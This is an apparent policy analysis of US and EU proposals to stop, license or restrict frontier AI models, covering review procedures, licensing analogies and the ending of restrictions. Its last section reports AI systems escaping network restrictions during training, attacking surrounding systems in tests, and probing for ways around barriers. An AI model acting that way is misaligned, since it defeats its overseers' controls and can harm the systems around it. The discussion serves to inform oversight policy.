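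Under a compromise in the June framework, the government could impose a temporary measure at once if harm was imminent. The measure would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. This allows for rare emergencies in which even a few hours matter, while leaving the lasting decision to someone outside the department.

The FRONTIER Act does more than Lutnick's letter did to make an official explain himself. Before issuing a final order, the Secretary must write down the facts and reasons for it. If the department has published methods for judging such dangers, it must also apply them to the model and include the results. At a hearing, the Secretary has the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports the order and must give the developer all the information he relied on. That rule has no exception for classified material, which favors developers but may tempt an official to leave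 his real reasons out of the record. The bill does not define "adequate evidence". The department runs the hearing, so the person who decides may work for the official who issued the order.

Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft try to stop officials from using another law to avoid these procedures. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order based on imminent catastrophic risk but issued under another statute would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. This rule would have been a strong argument against the June order if officials had cited such a risk. But it applies only to orders justified that way. An official could instead say that he was restricting foreign access to protect American technology, and the developer would then have to prove his real reason.

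### How long an order lasts and who reviews it

The FRONTIER Act provides for two kinds of order. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lapses after 45 days at most. Before issuing one, the Secretary must give the developer notice, a hearing and a chance to fix the problem. He can skip these steps if the danger is too urgent, but he must explain why in writing. He cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts. A final order requires full written findings and lasts 90 days, but the Secretary can renew it indefinitely if he makes new findings each time.

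Every order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets them. A developer can apply at any time to have an order lifted and must get an answer within 14 days. These rules would have given Anthropic much of what it lacked in June.

Court review is the weak part. No court could examine a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except to hear claims that the law itself is unconstitutional. A model could therefore stay off the market for 45 days, two and a half times as long as the June restriction lasted, without a judge considering the evidence. If the order lapsed on the last day, the developer might never get a ruling. Letting a judge review the order within a week would fix this, and the order could stay in force in the meantime.

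The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. The court must hear the case quickly, but it can overturn the order only if the order was unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion. A judge who merely thought the Secretary had probably misread the test would have to leave the order in place.

The AI Kill Switch Act lets a developer get to court sooner but offers fewer protections otherwise. A developer has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and must comply in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to respond, and if he or she doesn't, the request is treated as refused. The developer can challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. But the order has no expiry date, and the bill does not require the Secretary to lift it when the danger has passed, so a model could stay offline for years simply because the Secretary took no action.

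Breaking a FRONTIER order could bring penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could face 10 years in prison. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow fines of up to $20 million a day. It would also require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their systems, though this would not help with weights a developer has already published.

### The European Union's powers

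The EU's AI Act shows how a government can restrict a model without first finding an imminent danger. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It works through its AI Office and would normally proceed in stages:

1. The office asks the developer for documents and information, and may hold a discussion with it first.
2. If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.
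3. The Commission can require the developer to comply with the rules, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also accept the developer's own commitments and make them binding.
4. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A developer with €10 billion in turnover could owe €300 million in fines. The same fines apply to a developer that gives misleading information or refuses to let the office test its model.

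The Commission must tell the developer the exact grounds for a measure and normally give it at least 10 working days to respond. In an urgent case, the Commission can act first, but it must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. The developer can also challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

The Act is oddly vague about withdrawal, its heaviest measure. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but withdrawal need only be "necessary and appropriate". The general principle of proportionality still applies, so a court would probably expect the Commission to try a milder measure first.

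By December 2026, the Commission had held these enforcement powers for only four months, and a full inquiry could easily take longer. There was still little basis for judging how quickly or fairly the Commission would use them. In the United States, Congress had enacted none of the four proposals, so the June order remained the main example of officials stopping a model there.

### The disputed model under two bills

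Suppose the evaluator takes its result to Commerce on the day it finishes, 28 days before the planned release. The model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the developer is too small to need a licensed evaluator.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would normally have to hear the developer before issuing an order, because four weeks is enough time to do so. Suppose he does, then serves a provisional order on day 14, and the developer applies for a formal hearing the same day. The Secretary then has until day 44 to rule, 16 days after the planned release. If he rules for the developer, the provisional order lapses by day 51. If he issues a final order on day 44, it can run until day 134, and no court can consider the evidence before day 44.

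Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to convince a judge before day 28. After hearing the developer's objections to the test, the judge could easily conclude that the evidence did not yet show an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage, and the release would then go ahead on schedule.

If a second test with alarms and safeguards confirmed the danger, both bills would probably stop the model, and if it cleared the model, neither should. Until the dispute is settled, the FRONTIER Act would keep the model off the market, while Anthropic's draft would let it on. For a danger this large, holding the model for a few weeks is better, provided someone runs the second test in that time. The FRONTIER Act lets officials order a repeat assessment of the largest developers, but it would not guarantee one here.

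The comparison changes if the Secretary has a grudge against the developer. Under the FRONTIER Act, he could block the release for weeks by writing down plausible reasons, whereas Anthropic's draft would require him to persuade a judge first. A short provisional order, with a judge's review within seven days, would allow time for the test and make such abuse much harder.

The AI Kill Switch Act would not affect the release, because it does not cover models without revenue and because no incident has happened.

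### Anthropic's interest in its own proposal

The bill would bind Anthropic, the target of the June order, so the company has an obvious interest in how Congress writes the power to stop a model. On 10 June, two days before that order, its chief executive called for the government to be able to block dangerous models, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to protect its dominance. The framework's thresholds weaken that accusation, because they would exempt companies that earn no more than $500 million a year from AI and spend no more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

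By October, the main complaint was that the rules were too weak. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, concluded that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than it worried about the government's ability to enforce rules against everyone. The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan called the bill "astonishingly bad". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought it "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had offered, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act in its rulemaking and shutdown power. He added that someone who took safety seriously might still prefer a weaker shutdown power if they did not trust the executive branch to use it responsibly.

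The June order lends that defence some support, but the defence justifies only part of the draft. Distrust of officials is a good reason to require a judge, but it does not explain why the judge should be unable to stop a model that could help make a chemical weapon, or why the danger must be imminent even when the court has had months to examine it.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said the draft put the company's June ideas into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out some of what the company would like passed. He said the aim was to let Commerce ask a court, with support from an independent evaluator's assessment, to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards. That aim is broader than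 the imminence requirement described in press accounts of the draft, so Anthropic could meet some of the criticism by changing the text to match. Mowshowitz answered that a company that circulates a bill is asking for what the bill contains.

They also disagreed about state laws. The draft would override some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, although Anthropic had written in June that states should keep full authority unless Congress passed a strong federal law. Cimino promised to revise the draft so that states kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. Mowshowitz did not think the draft was strong enough to justify overriding any state laws. The FRONTIER Act has a similar clause, which the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says is aimed at laws such as those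 in California, New York and Illinois. ARI thinks a federal law should not override any state laws unless it meets several minimum conditions, including mandatory safety standards and a clear procedure for pausing a model's deployment.

### Federal legislation in December 2026

In late September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the negotiators had no agreement and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election. Democrats then won both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). When the new Congress meets in January, unfinished bills lapse and their sponsors must introduce them again.

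Politico reported that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. According to Lau and colleagues, the new version would override only state laws that are less strict, expand incident reporting, and require disclosure and audits when developers use AI to build new models with little human involvement. Lieu planned to push for the AI Kill Switch Act again, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Other members wanted to go further and require approval or a pause before release.

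Democrats cannot pass any of this alone. They would need at least four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require in the Senate. President Trump, who has dismissed calls to slow AI down, could then veto the bill. Overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, which means about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators if every Democrat voted in favour. Trump might be more willing to sign a bill that gave a member of his own cabinet the power to stop models. But many Democrats objected to how his administration used that kind of power in June, and they may insist on involving a judge.

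## Requiring a licence before training or release

A power to stop models works only if an official notices the danger and acts in time. Under a licence regime, a developer may not train or release a model until the government has agreed. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator makes a firm test its product and uses the results to decide whether the firm may take the next step, such as selling it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, decides whether companies may sell new medicines.

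Carpenter and Ezell argue that the tests and the veto strengthen each other. A regulator usually wants more evidence than a firm would gather for itself, so the firm tests more. The regulator can also influence how the firm runs the tests, because the firm cannot sell anything without them. Even a profitable drug company has reason to cooperate, since it expects to earn more from its next products than from its old ones.

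### How medicines, aircraft and reactors get approval

The FDA, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission all follow roughly the same seven steps.

| Step | Medicines | Aircraft | Nuclear reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | The company registers the drug before trying it on people, and later applies to sell it | The manufacturer applies for a certificate for a type of aircraft | The company applies to build and then to operate, or for one licence that covers both |
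| Required tests | Animal tests, then human trials in three phases | Ground and flight tests that follow an agreed plan | Analysis of the design and the site, then tests before full operation |
| Standard | Safe and effective for its stated use | The safety rules that the agency applies to that type | Adequate protection of public health and safety |
| Decision | Approval or refusal of the drug | A certificate for the design, and another for each aircraft | A permit or licence, with a chance for the public to seek a hearing |
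| Conditions | A label with approved uses and warnings | Operating limits and maintenance | Limits on how the company may run the reactor |
| Monitoring | Further trials and reports of side effects | Reports of defects | Inspectors based at the plant |
| Withdrawal | The agency removes the drug from sale | The agency orders repairs or grounds the type | The agency orders a shutdown or revokes the licence |

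The FDA gained its veto over drugs in stages. A 1906 law let officials inspect and remove medicines only after they had gone on sale. In 1937, a company sold a liquid medicine for strep throat after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not whether it was toxic. It contained a poison used as antifreeze, and *Certified Safe* puts the death toll at over 100. Congress then required evidence of safety before sale but gave the FDA only 60 days to refuse a drug. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended this to 180 days and also required proof that a drug worked.

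*Certified Safe* bases its proposal on the FAA's process and notes that American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and the report's publication in 2024. Pilots and air traffic controllers deserve some of the credit. An approval is also reliable only if the people who check the tests are reliable. The FAA let Boeing's employees do much of the checking before it certified the 737 MAX, and two of these aircraft crashed abroad in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

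AI licensing proposals generally follow the rule for medicines, which nobody may sell until they have been approved. Some also use the FAA's practice of settling the requirements for each aircraft design with its manufacturer. Licences for training resemble the permit a company needs before it builds a nuclear reactor, because both apply before the dangerous thing exists.

### Proposals for licensing AI

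In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons for regulating frontier models specifically. A model may have dangerous abilities that nobody predicted, its developer may be unable to prevent misuse after release, and the same abilities may soon spread to other people. They suggested licensing deployment "and potentially the development" of such models, but also considered a supervisory authority that could punish violations but would not approve anything in advance. Under their proposed standards, the assessed risk would determine whether a developer releases a model freely, with safeguards, or not at all.

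Later that year, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a bipartisan framework for legislation that called for licensing advanced models. In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024) described where such licences could apply. In his example, Microsoft would need a licence for a data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. A government could instead require only the release licence and check at that point how the developer had trained the model. This would involve less paperwork, but the check would come too late if a hostile state had stolen the weights during training.

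Under the procedure described in *Certified Safe*, a developer planning to train a model above a high compute threshold would first submit its timetable, its safety and security measures, and a forecast of how the model's abilities would grow. While the model trained under supervision, the regulator would list the requirements for release and the developer would plan an experiment to test each one. The regulator would then check the results and issue a "deployment card" stating how the developer could use the model and what precautions it had to keep taking.

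One requirement might be that the disputed model reach a power company's controls in no more than 5% of attempts on a realistic network. If the developer had forecast a 5% success rate at the halfway point of training and the model had reached 20% by then, the regulator would know not to rely on the developer's other forecasts. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that writing a complete list of requirements and designing a reliable experiment for each are among the hardest parts of its plan. It also raises the concern that developers would use unapproved models internally.

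ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief from a group that campaigns against superintelligence, proposes three licences:

- a training licence for models that use more than 10^25 operations
- a compute licence for data centres that can perform more than 10^17 operations a second, which would have to track their hardware and check their customers' identities
- an application licence for developers that build products on a licensed model, who would declare the purpose and the sector

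An application that closely resembled an earlier one would get automatic approval if the model's abilities had not grown significantly. A board could order a dangerous model to be shut down. The regulator would be independent and could fund itself through fees from the companies it regulated.

ControlAI's compute threshold looks low. About 100 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would reach it, yet a data centre of that size would need more than three years to complete a training run of 10^25 operations. The threshold would make it harder to split a training run among small sites, but it would also burden many businesses that could not train a frontier model on their own.

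### Which bills could refuse a release

Several recent US bills would require government scrutiny before release, but most would not let officials refuse permission because of what they found.

Hawley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a testing programme, and developers that failed to comply would owe at least $1 million a day. A developer would have to take part in the programme before deploying its model, but would not have to pass the tests. According to the bill's text on Congress.wiki, the department would also have 360 days to recommend a permanent system to Congress. The department's options could include nationalisation if superintelligence seemed likely to arise, so the bill could eventually lead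 to controls stricter than a licence.

Senator Mark Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act of July 2026 would require developers to give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would cover any model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that someone could modify to do so, according to the text published by Warner's office (2026). Officials would learn a great deal from the weights, but the developer would not need their approval to release the model. The minimum fine for ignoring the rule would be $100,000 a day, or about $36.5 million a year, which a large developer might treat as a business expense.

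Another bill would have created an AI Safety Board with 45 days' access to a model before release, but opponents blocked it in the Senate in September 2026. Forty-five days is long enough for serious tests. But unless a statute also gives the board the power to refuse release, the developer can release the model on day 46 whatever the board has found.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go much further. It would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause advanced AI development until the department had set rules. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying an advanced system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Of these four bills, only this one clearly includes a power to refuse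 release.

The pause would cover models trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the three state laws. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system during the pause, or deploy one that was not yet on the market. A finished model such as the disputed one would have to wait even if it failed every one of 1,000 attempts on a realistic network. As Casper and colleagues argued, a count of operations can justify light duties but is a poor basis for a ban. If the rule against modification covers models already on sale, it could also prevent developers from retraining them to fix dangerous flaws.

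The pause would end only when the department was fully staffed and had made its rules. A president could therefore prolong it by leaving posts empty, and writing federal rules is slow even when officials want to finish. A fixed end date would prevent an indefinite pause, but the pause might then end before the department was ready.

The bill would ban superintelligence permanently, so the approval process would not apply to it. The sponsors' descriptions of superintelligence differ. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, includes systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. Their announcement of the bill, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to systems that exceed human performance across most domains, and The Standard describes the bill's definition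 in similar terms. Both of the sponsors' descriptions also cover systems capable of disempowering humanity. A model that only equals people at many tasks might fall under the first description but not the second. Under the second, officials would still need a way to measure "most domains". These uncertainties matter because individuals could face up to 20 years in prison.

### Defining the product and measuring the danger

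Carpenter and Ezell think drug regulation would suit frontier AI poorly if it were simply copied. A drug is a specific molecule, so regulators can pool results from thousands of patients who took it. AI developers keep changing their models, and customers can retrain them or connect them to new tools, so a test of the original model may reveal little about a modified one. The company offering the modified model may also lack the information needed to test it properly.

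Supporters of licensing can reply that a regulator need not treat every change as a new product. ControlAI's automatic approval would let minor updates through, but many minor updates can add up to a major one. Suppose the disputed model passed with a 3% success rate and each monthly update added one percentage point. No single update would look important, but the model would exceed the 5% limit within three months. The regulator should therefore compare each version with the one it tested rather than with last month's version. Even then, the regulator would struggle with changes made by customers.

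The second difficulty is that nobody knows everything that could go wrong. Regulators have studied liver damage from drugs for decades and have established ways to measure it. Carpenter and Ezell contrast this with AI, where experts may be unable to estimate the probability of the harms they can name, and may not have thought of others. Financial regulators had a similar problem before the 2008 crisis, when their stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

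Even for a known danger, a clean test record can be less reassuring than it looks. If a failure has probability p in each independent trial, the chance of seeing none in n trials is

(1 − p)^n

If none of 3,000 patients suffers liver failure, the true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, because at a higher rate the chance of seeing no cases would be less than about 5%. More generally, if n trials produce no failures, the true rate is probably below about 3 ÷ n. The same reasoning applies to 3,000 harmless test runs of an AI model. But if customers give the model a million tasks a day, a rate just below 1 in 1,000 could still mean nearly 1,000 failures a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is doubtful when attackers look for situations that the testers missed.

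Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation. They expect governments to learn from lighter rules first, such as registration and incident reports, as the United States did with medicines before 1938. But they admit that the worst harms might leave a society unable to recover and apply what it had learned. Supporters of licensing can add that a regulator may limit a model's use while the regulator is still learning, without first estimating the probability of every disaster. Uncertainty is a good reason not to treat a licence as proof of safety, but a weaker reason to let developers release the most dangerous models without one.

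A model can also cause harm before the regulator decides whether to allow its release. A failed drug usually goes unused, but thieves can steal an unreleased model's weights, and its developer can use it internally. This is the main argument for a training licence. Carpenter and Ezell point out that companies renting out computing power could help regulators detect large training runs, which need a lot of it. But nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, so a training licence has to depend mostly on the developer's security and plans. Refusing a licence because the model might prove dangerous would require much stronger evidence than refusing one because the developer stores model weights carelessly.

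### Delay, dominant firms and political favour

Delay hurts AI developers because models go out of date quickly. If a model would have led the market for a year, a 90-day review uses up a quarter of that time. Carpenter and Ezell observe that most of the cost of drug approval comes from the required experiments rather than the agency's decision, so a deadline for officials solves only part of the problem. A regulator could shorten the process by publishing its tests early and letting developers start on them during training.

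A licensing regulator would need enough skilled staff. Smith considers speed perhaps the most important quality in an AI regulator, but notes that expertise in machine learning is concentrated in companies and universities. US agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, according to Carpenter and Ezell, and have nothing comparable for AI. A regulator overseeing a handful of frontier developers would need far fewer people, but it would have to compete with those developers for staff.

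Smith also warns that excessive rules could entrench a few powerful companies. If the required tests cost $20 million, they would take 1% of yearly revenue from a company that earns $2 billion but 40% from one that earns $50 million. Several of Anderljung's co-authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which explains some of the suspicion about their proposal but does not make it wrong. A legislature could reduce the risk of entrenchment by exempting weaker models, charging fees in proportion to revenue and paying for a public test facility.

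These measures do not fully answer the objection. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval regulation may work best when there are only a few firms to watch, so a regulator might welcome the concentration that critics fear. A regulator funded by fees from five companies may also hesitate to offend them. Congress could set the total budget itself and use the fees only to reimburse the Treasury.

Officials could also use licences to reward political friends and punish critics. ControlAI would have a commission make the decision instead of a single official, with members from both parties serving staggered terms. The commission would offer real protection only if a president could not dismiss its members for an unwelcome decision. The free-speech limits on permit schemes would also push a legislature to set clear standards and provide quick access to a court.

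Favouritism is a danger even without a licensing law. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) report in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners when no such law was in force. A statute with published standards and a right of appeal would be better than private requests. But it would also give officials a lawful veto over every covered model, and a careless legislature could grant that veto without the standards or the appeal.

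### Open weights and foreign developers

A licence usually comes with conditions, and the regulator can withdraw it if the holder breaks them. Neither safeguard works well once a developer has published a model's weights, because the developer can no longer monitor or recall the copies. Critics fear that a regulator would therefore refuse every application to publish weights. Independent researchers would then lose the chance to study these models, and small companies would have to rent them from large ones.

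The best reply is to require a separate licence for publishing weights, with tests designed for that kind of release. An evaluator would try to remove the model's safeguards and retrain it for attacks, as criminals could. A model that remained harmless could be published without lasting conditions. Many weaker models would pass, but the disputed model probably would not, because its safeguards are the developer's main answer to the evaluator's result.

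The United States could require a licence for any model sold to American customers, including one that runs on servers abroad. But it could not easily stop a foreign company from training a model in its own country, or prevent an attacker there from using it. Carpenter and Ezell warn that strict rules may push research towards countries with weaker ones. They conclude that international coordination matters more for AI than for medicines because the danger can cross borders.

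European countries once had weaker drug rules than the United States, but they tightened theirs rather than causing the United States to weaken its own, which gives some reason for optimism. A large market can influence other countries if foreign companies want access to it. European drug rules took decades to change, though, and a government pursuing a military advantage from AI may care little about selling to Americans. Sanders and Casar would seek international agreements and use export controls, which might slow such a government but would not guarantee its cooperation.

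When a regulator compares an applicant's model with what attackers already have, it should include the best available foreign models. It should not assume that a foreign rival will catch up next month, because that assumption would rule out every restriction, including good ones.

### The disputed model applies for a licence

Suppose a licensing statute is in force and the developer applies 28 days before its planned release. It must show that the model reaches the controls in no more than 5% of attempts on a realistic network with safeguards on the model turned on. The dates below are invented.

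| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer submits its own tests, the evaluator's report and its objections to that report |
| 10 | The regulator accepts the application as complete |
| 30 | A second evaluator finishes 40 attempts on a new replica, at two a day |
| 35 | The evaluator reports three successes, or 7.5% |
| 50 | At a hearing, the developer shows that an alarm was broken during one of the successful attempts |
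| 60 | The regulator refuses the licence |
| 70 | The developer appeals |
| 100 | An appeal panel sets the refusal aside and orders a larger test |
| 120 | The evaluator finishes 400 attempts on ten replicas |
| 130 | The regulator makes a new decision |

The developer argues that a working alarm would have stopped one of the three successful attacks, so it counts 2 successes in 40 attempts. That is exactly 5%, so the model passes. The regulator discards the attempt with the faulty alarm and counts 2 successes in 39, or 5.1%, so the model fails. A decision this important should not depend on how officials count one attempt. Even if all 3 successes count, the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 20%.

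The larger test is far more informative. If the model succeeds in 10 of 400 attempts, the true rate is probably between 1% and 4%, and the model should pass. If it succeeds in 30, the rate is probably between 5% and 11%, and the refusal was right. If the regulator had paid for ten replicas at the start, it would have had this evidence by day 30. The shortage of test equipment caused more of the delay than the developer's right to a hearing.

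The review could also stall at points the table does not show. Officials might keep asking for documents and never declare the application complete, so the statute should give them one chance to list what is missing. The application might wait in a queue for an evaluator. The developer might improve its safeguards on day 40 and ask the regulator to judge the new version. In that case, the regulator should repeat only the tests the change could affect. An appeal panel that could not order its own test might send the case back for a full new review.

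If the model passes on day 130, it reaches the market 102 days late. If each day of delay costs customers $10 million, the total is about $1 billion. A staged licence could reduce this cost by letting vetted security firms use the model from day 35 while the dispute continued. In the earlier illustration, limiting access this way cost 15% as much as a complete stop and averted four-fifths as much harm. At that rate, seven days of complete delay and 95 days of limited access would cost about $210 million. The hospitals could have their networks checked from day 35, and the regulator could learn from how the firms used the model.

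If the larger test went well, the developer could next offer public access on its own servers. Publishing the weights would come last, after some months without a serious incident and a separate test with the safeguards removed. If the model failed, the regulator could keep it at the first stage or withdraw it, depending on whether the vetted firms had kept it secure.

A conditional licence can fail if officials grant permission and then fail to enforce the conditions. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. An AI regulator could allow each wider release only if the developer had met the earlier conditions, such as monitoring. This would give the regulator no leverage over a developer after the final release, and no control over copies of the weights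 that the developer had already published.

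## Reviewing, relaxing and ending restrictions

If a government holds the disputed model back because nobody knows how dangerous it is, new evidence can remove the justification. In the earlier illustration, a $2 billion restriction was worth its cost only if the probability of a blackout was above 4%. If further tests lower the estimate from 5% to 1%, the restriction is no longer worth its cost, even though imposing it was reasonable. The case for the restriction can also weaken without further tests, for example because power companies have repaired their networks or attackers have found an equally capable model elsewhere.

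### Why officials keep restrictions too long

If an official lifts the order and an attack follows, everyone will know who lifted it. The hospitals will never learn which flaws the model would have found if the order stays in place, so few people will blame the regulator for a later break-in. Suppose the public blames officials for all the harm they allow but for only a fiftieth of the benefits they block. An official trying to avoid blame would then keep the $2 billion restriction until the probability fell below 0.08%, instead of 4%.

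The bias is weaker when people know what they are missing. In 1988, AIDS activists protested outside US Food and Drug Administration headquarters to demand access to experimental drugs, and the agency later made it easier to get some of them before full approval. Customers who lost Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 also knew what they had lost, which may have helped end that order within 18 days. Nobody outside the developer and the evaluator has used the disputed model, so most complaints would come from the developer, and officials could dismiss those as self-interested.

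### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into E. coli, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974, he and ten other scientists published a letter, which had no legal force, asking researchers everywhere to put off experiments that used tumour viruses or would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance.

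In February 1975, about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work on recombinant DNA could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them, and a few experiments should not go ahead. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into guidelines for the researchers it funded, and in late 1978 it began to loosen the rules. By the early 1980s, most experiments needed little special containment.

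No one is known to have fallen ill from recombinant DNA research. During the moratorium, this was not evidence of safety, because researchers were not doing the experiments. After 1976, it could have meant either that the new organisms were harmless or that the containment was working. Direct tests were more informative. Government scientists put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into E. coli and exposed mice to the bacteria, which proved far less infectious than the virus itself. Other research indicated that the laboratory strain of E. coli survived poorly in the human gut.

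Many of the people at Asilomar were setting conditions for research they wanted to do themselves. They turned out to be right about most of the risks, but a government that copied the arrangement for AI would rely on developers to decide when their own work was safe enough.

### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it for spam, impersonation and fake news. It released the weights of a small version immediately, larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. By then OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

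This finding had at least three possible explanations. GPT-2 might have been too weak to be worth misusing, the delay might have given others time to prepare, or misuse might have gone unnoticed because machine-written spam looks much like any other spam. Outside researchers had found that people could retrain GPT-2 to write extremist propaganda, so it was capable of harm. Two graduate students had published a model of similar size in August, which reduced whatever protection the last three months of waiting provided.

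The staged release had few drawbacks and gave researchers time to work on detecting machine-written text. OpenAI could stop after any stage, but it could not withdraw a version once it had published the weights. The few apparent problems with the smaller versions were also weak evidence about the larger ones, which OpenAI had withheld because they were more capable.

A short calculation shows how much an uneventful period proves. Let q be the probability that a model is dangerous at the start, and h the chance that a dangerous model would cause a visible incident during the period. If a safe model never causes one, then after a period without incidents the probability of danger is

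q × (1 − h) ÷ (1 − q × h)

Suppose q is 30%, roughly the figure for a model that had failed one test in the earlier illustration. While a model is under a complete hold, h is close to zero, so the probability stays at 30% however long the hold lasts. If limited access raises h to 20%, three quiet months lower the probability to about 26%, and if wide access raises h to 60%, they lower it to about 15%. A quiet year under a complete hold is therefore not evidence that the hold works or that the model is safe.

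### Expiry, renewal and repair

A restriction with an expiry date ends unless someone renews it, but renewal can become routine. In 2001, the USA PATRIOT Act gave 16 surveillance powers an expiry date at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and extended the other two several times before letting them lapse in 2020.

Requiring fresh evidence for each renewal makes this harder, but under a badly written rule, a dangerous model could be released because the original evidence was so strong that nobody had anything to add. To prevent that, the regulator should use short orders only while a question remains open. Once a reliable test has confirmed the danger, it should seek a longer restriction through a full hearing, with fixed dates for review. A regulator might also hold back evidence to justify later renewals, so evidence should count as fresh only if the regulator could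 not reasonably have produced it earlier.

Triggers need review too. If better training methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take a tenth as many in a little over three years, and a fixed threshold would no longer cover it. Under SB 53, California's yearly review can only recommend new definitions, which the legislature has to enact. A legislature could instead let the regulator move a threshold within a set range, and require it to publish which models each change would add or remove. Companies would lobby at every review, which is a reason to hold reviews on a fixed schedule rather than on request.

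Staged release lets a government relax a restriction before it is sure that doing so is safe, and putting the model into real use raises h. But vetted security firms are unlikely to attack a power grid, so their good behaviour is weak evidence of what criminals would do. Officials can also leave a model at the first stage indefinitely. Each stage should therefore have a date by which the regulator must either allow the next one or explain what evidence is missing.

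The developer also needs a way to show that it has fixed a defect. It could submit a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A good safety case includes the assumptions it relies on. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent got past network restrictions during training. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, OpenAI had assumed in its safety case that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Because OpenAI had stated the first assumption, it could identify at once what had gone wrong.

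A safety case usually rests on tests, and a developer can pass a test without having solved the problem. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI built a simulated test designed to induce models to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of runs and Astra in none. But in the UK AI Security Institute's simulation, a pre-release version of Astra made attacks that nobody had requested. The two tests differed, so neither result disproves the other, but a regulator that had seen only OpenAI's result would have been too confident. Anthropic also admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of the severe misbehaviour its models later showed in cybersecurity tests.

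Test results also go out of date. OpenAI observed that earlier models stopped when they met a technical barrier, but a newer one often kept looking for a way around it. New evidence can therefore justify tightening a restriction as well as relaxing it.

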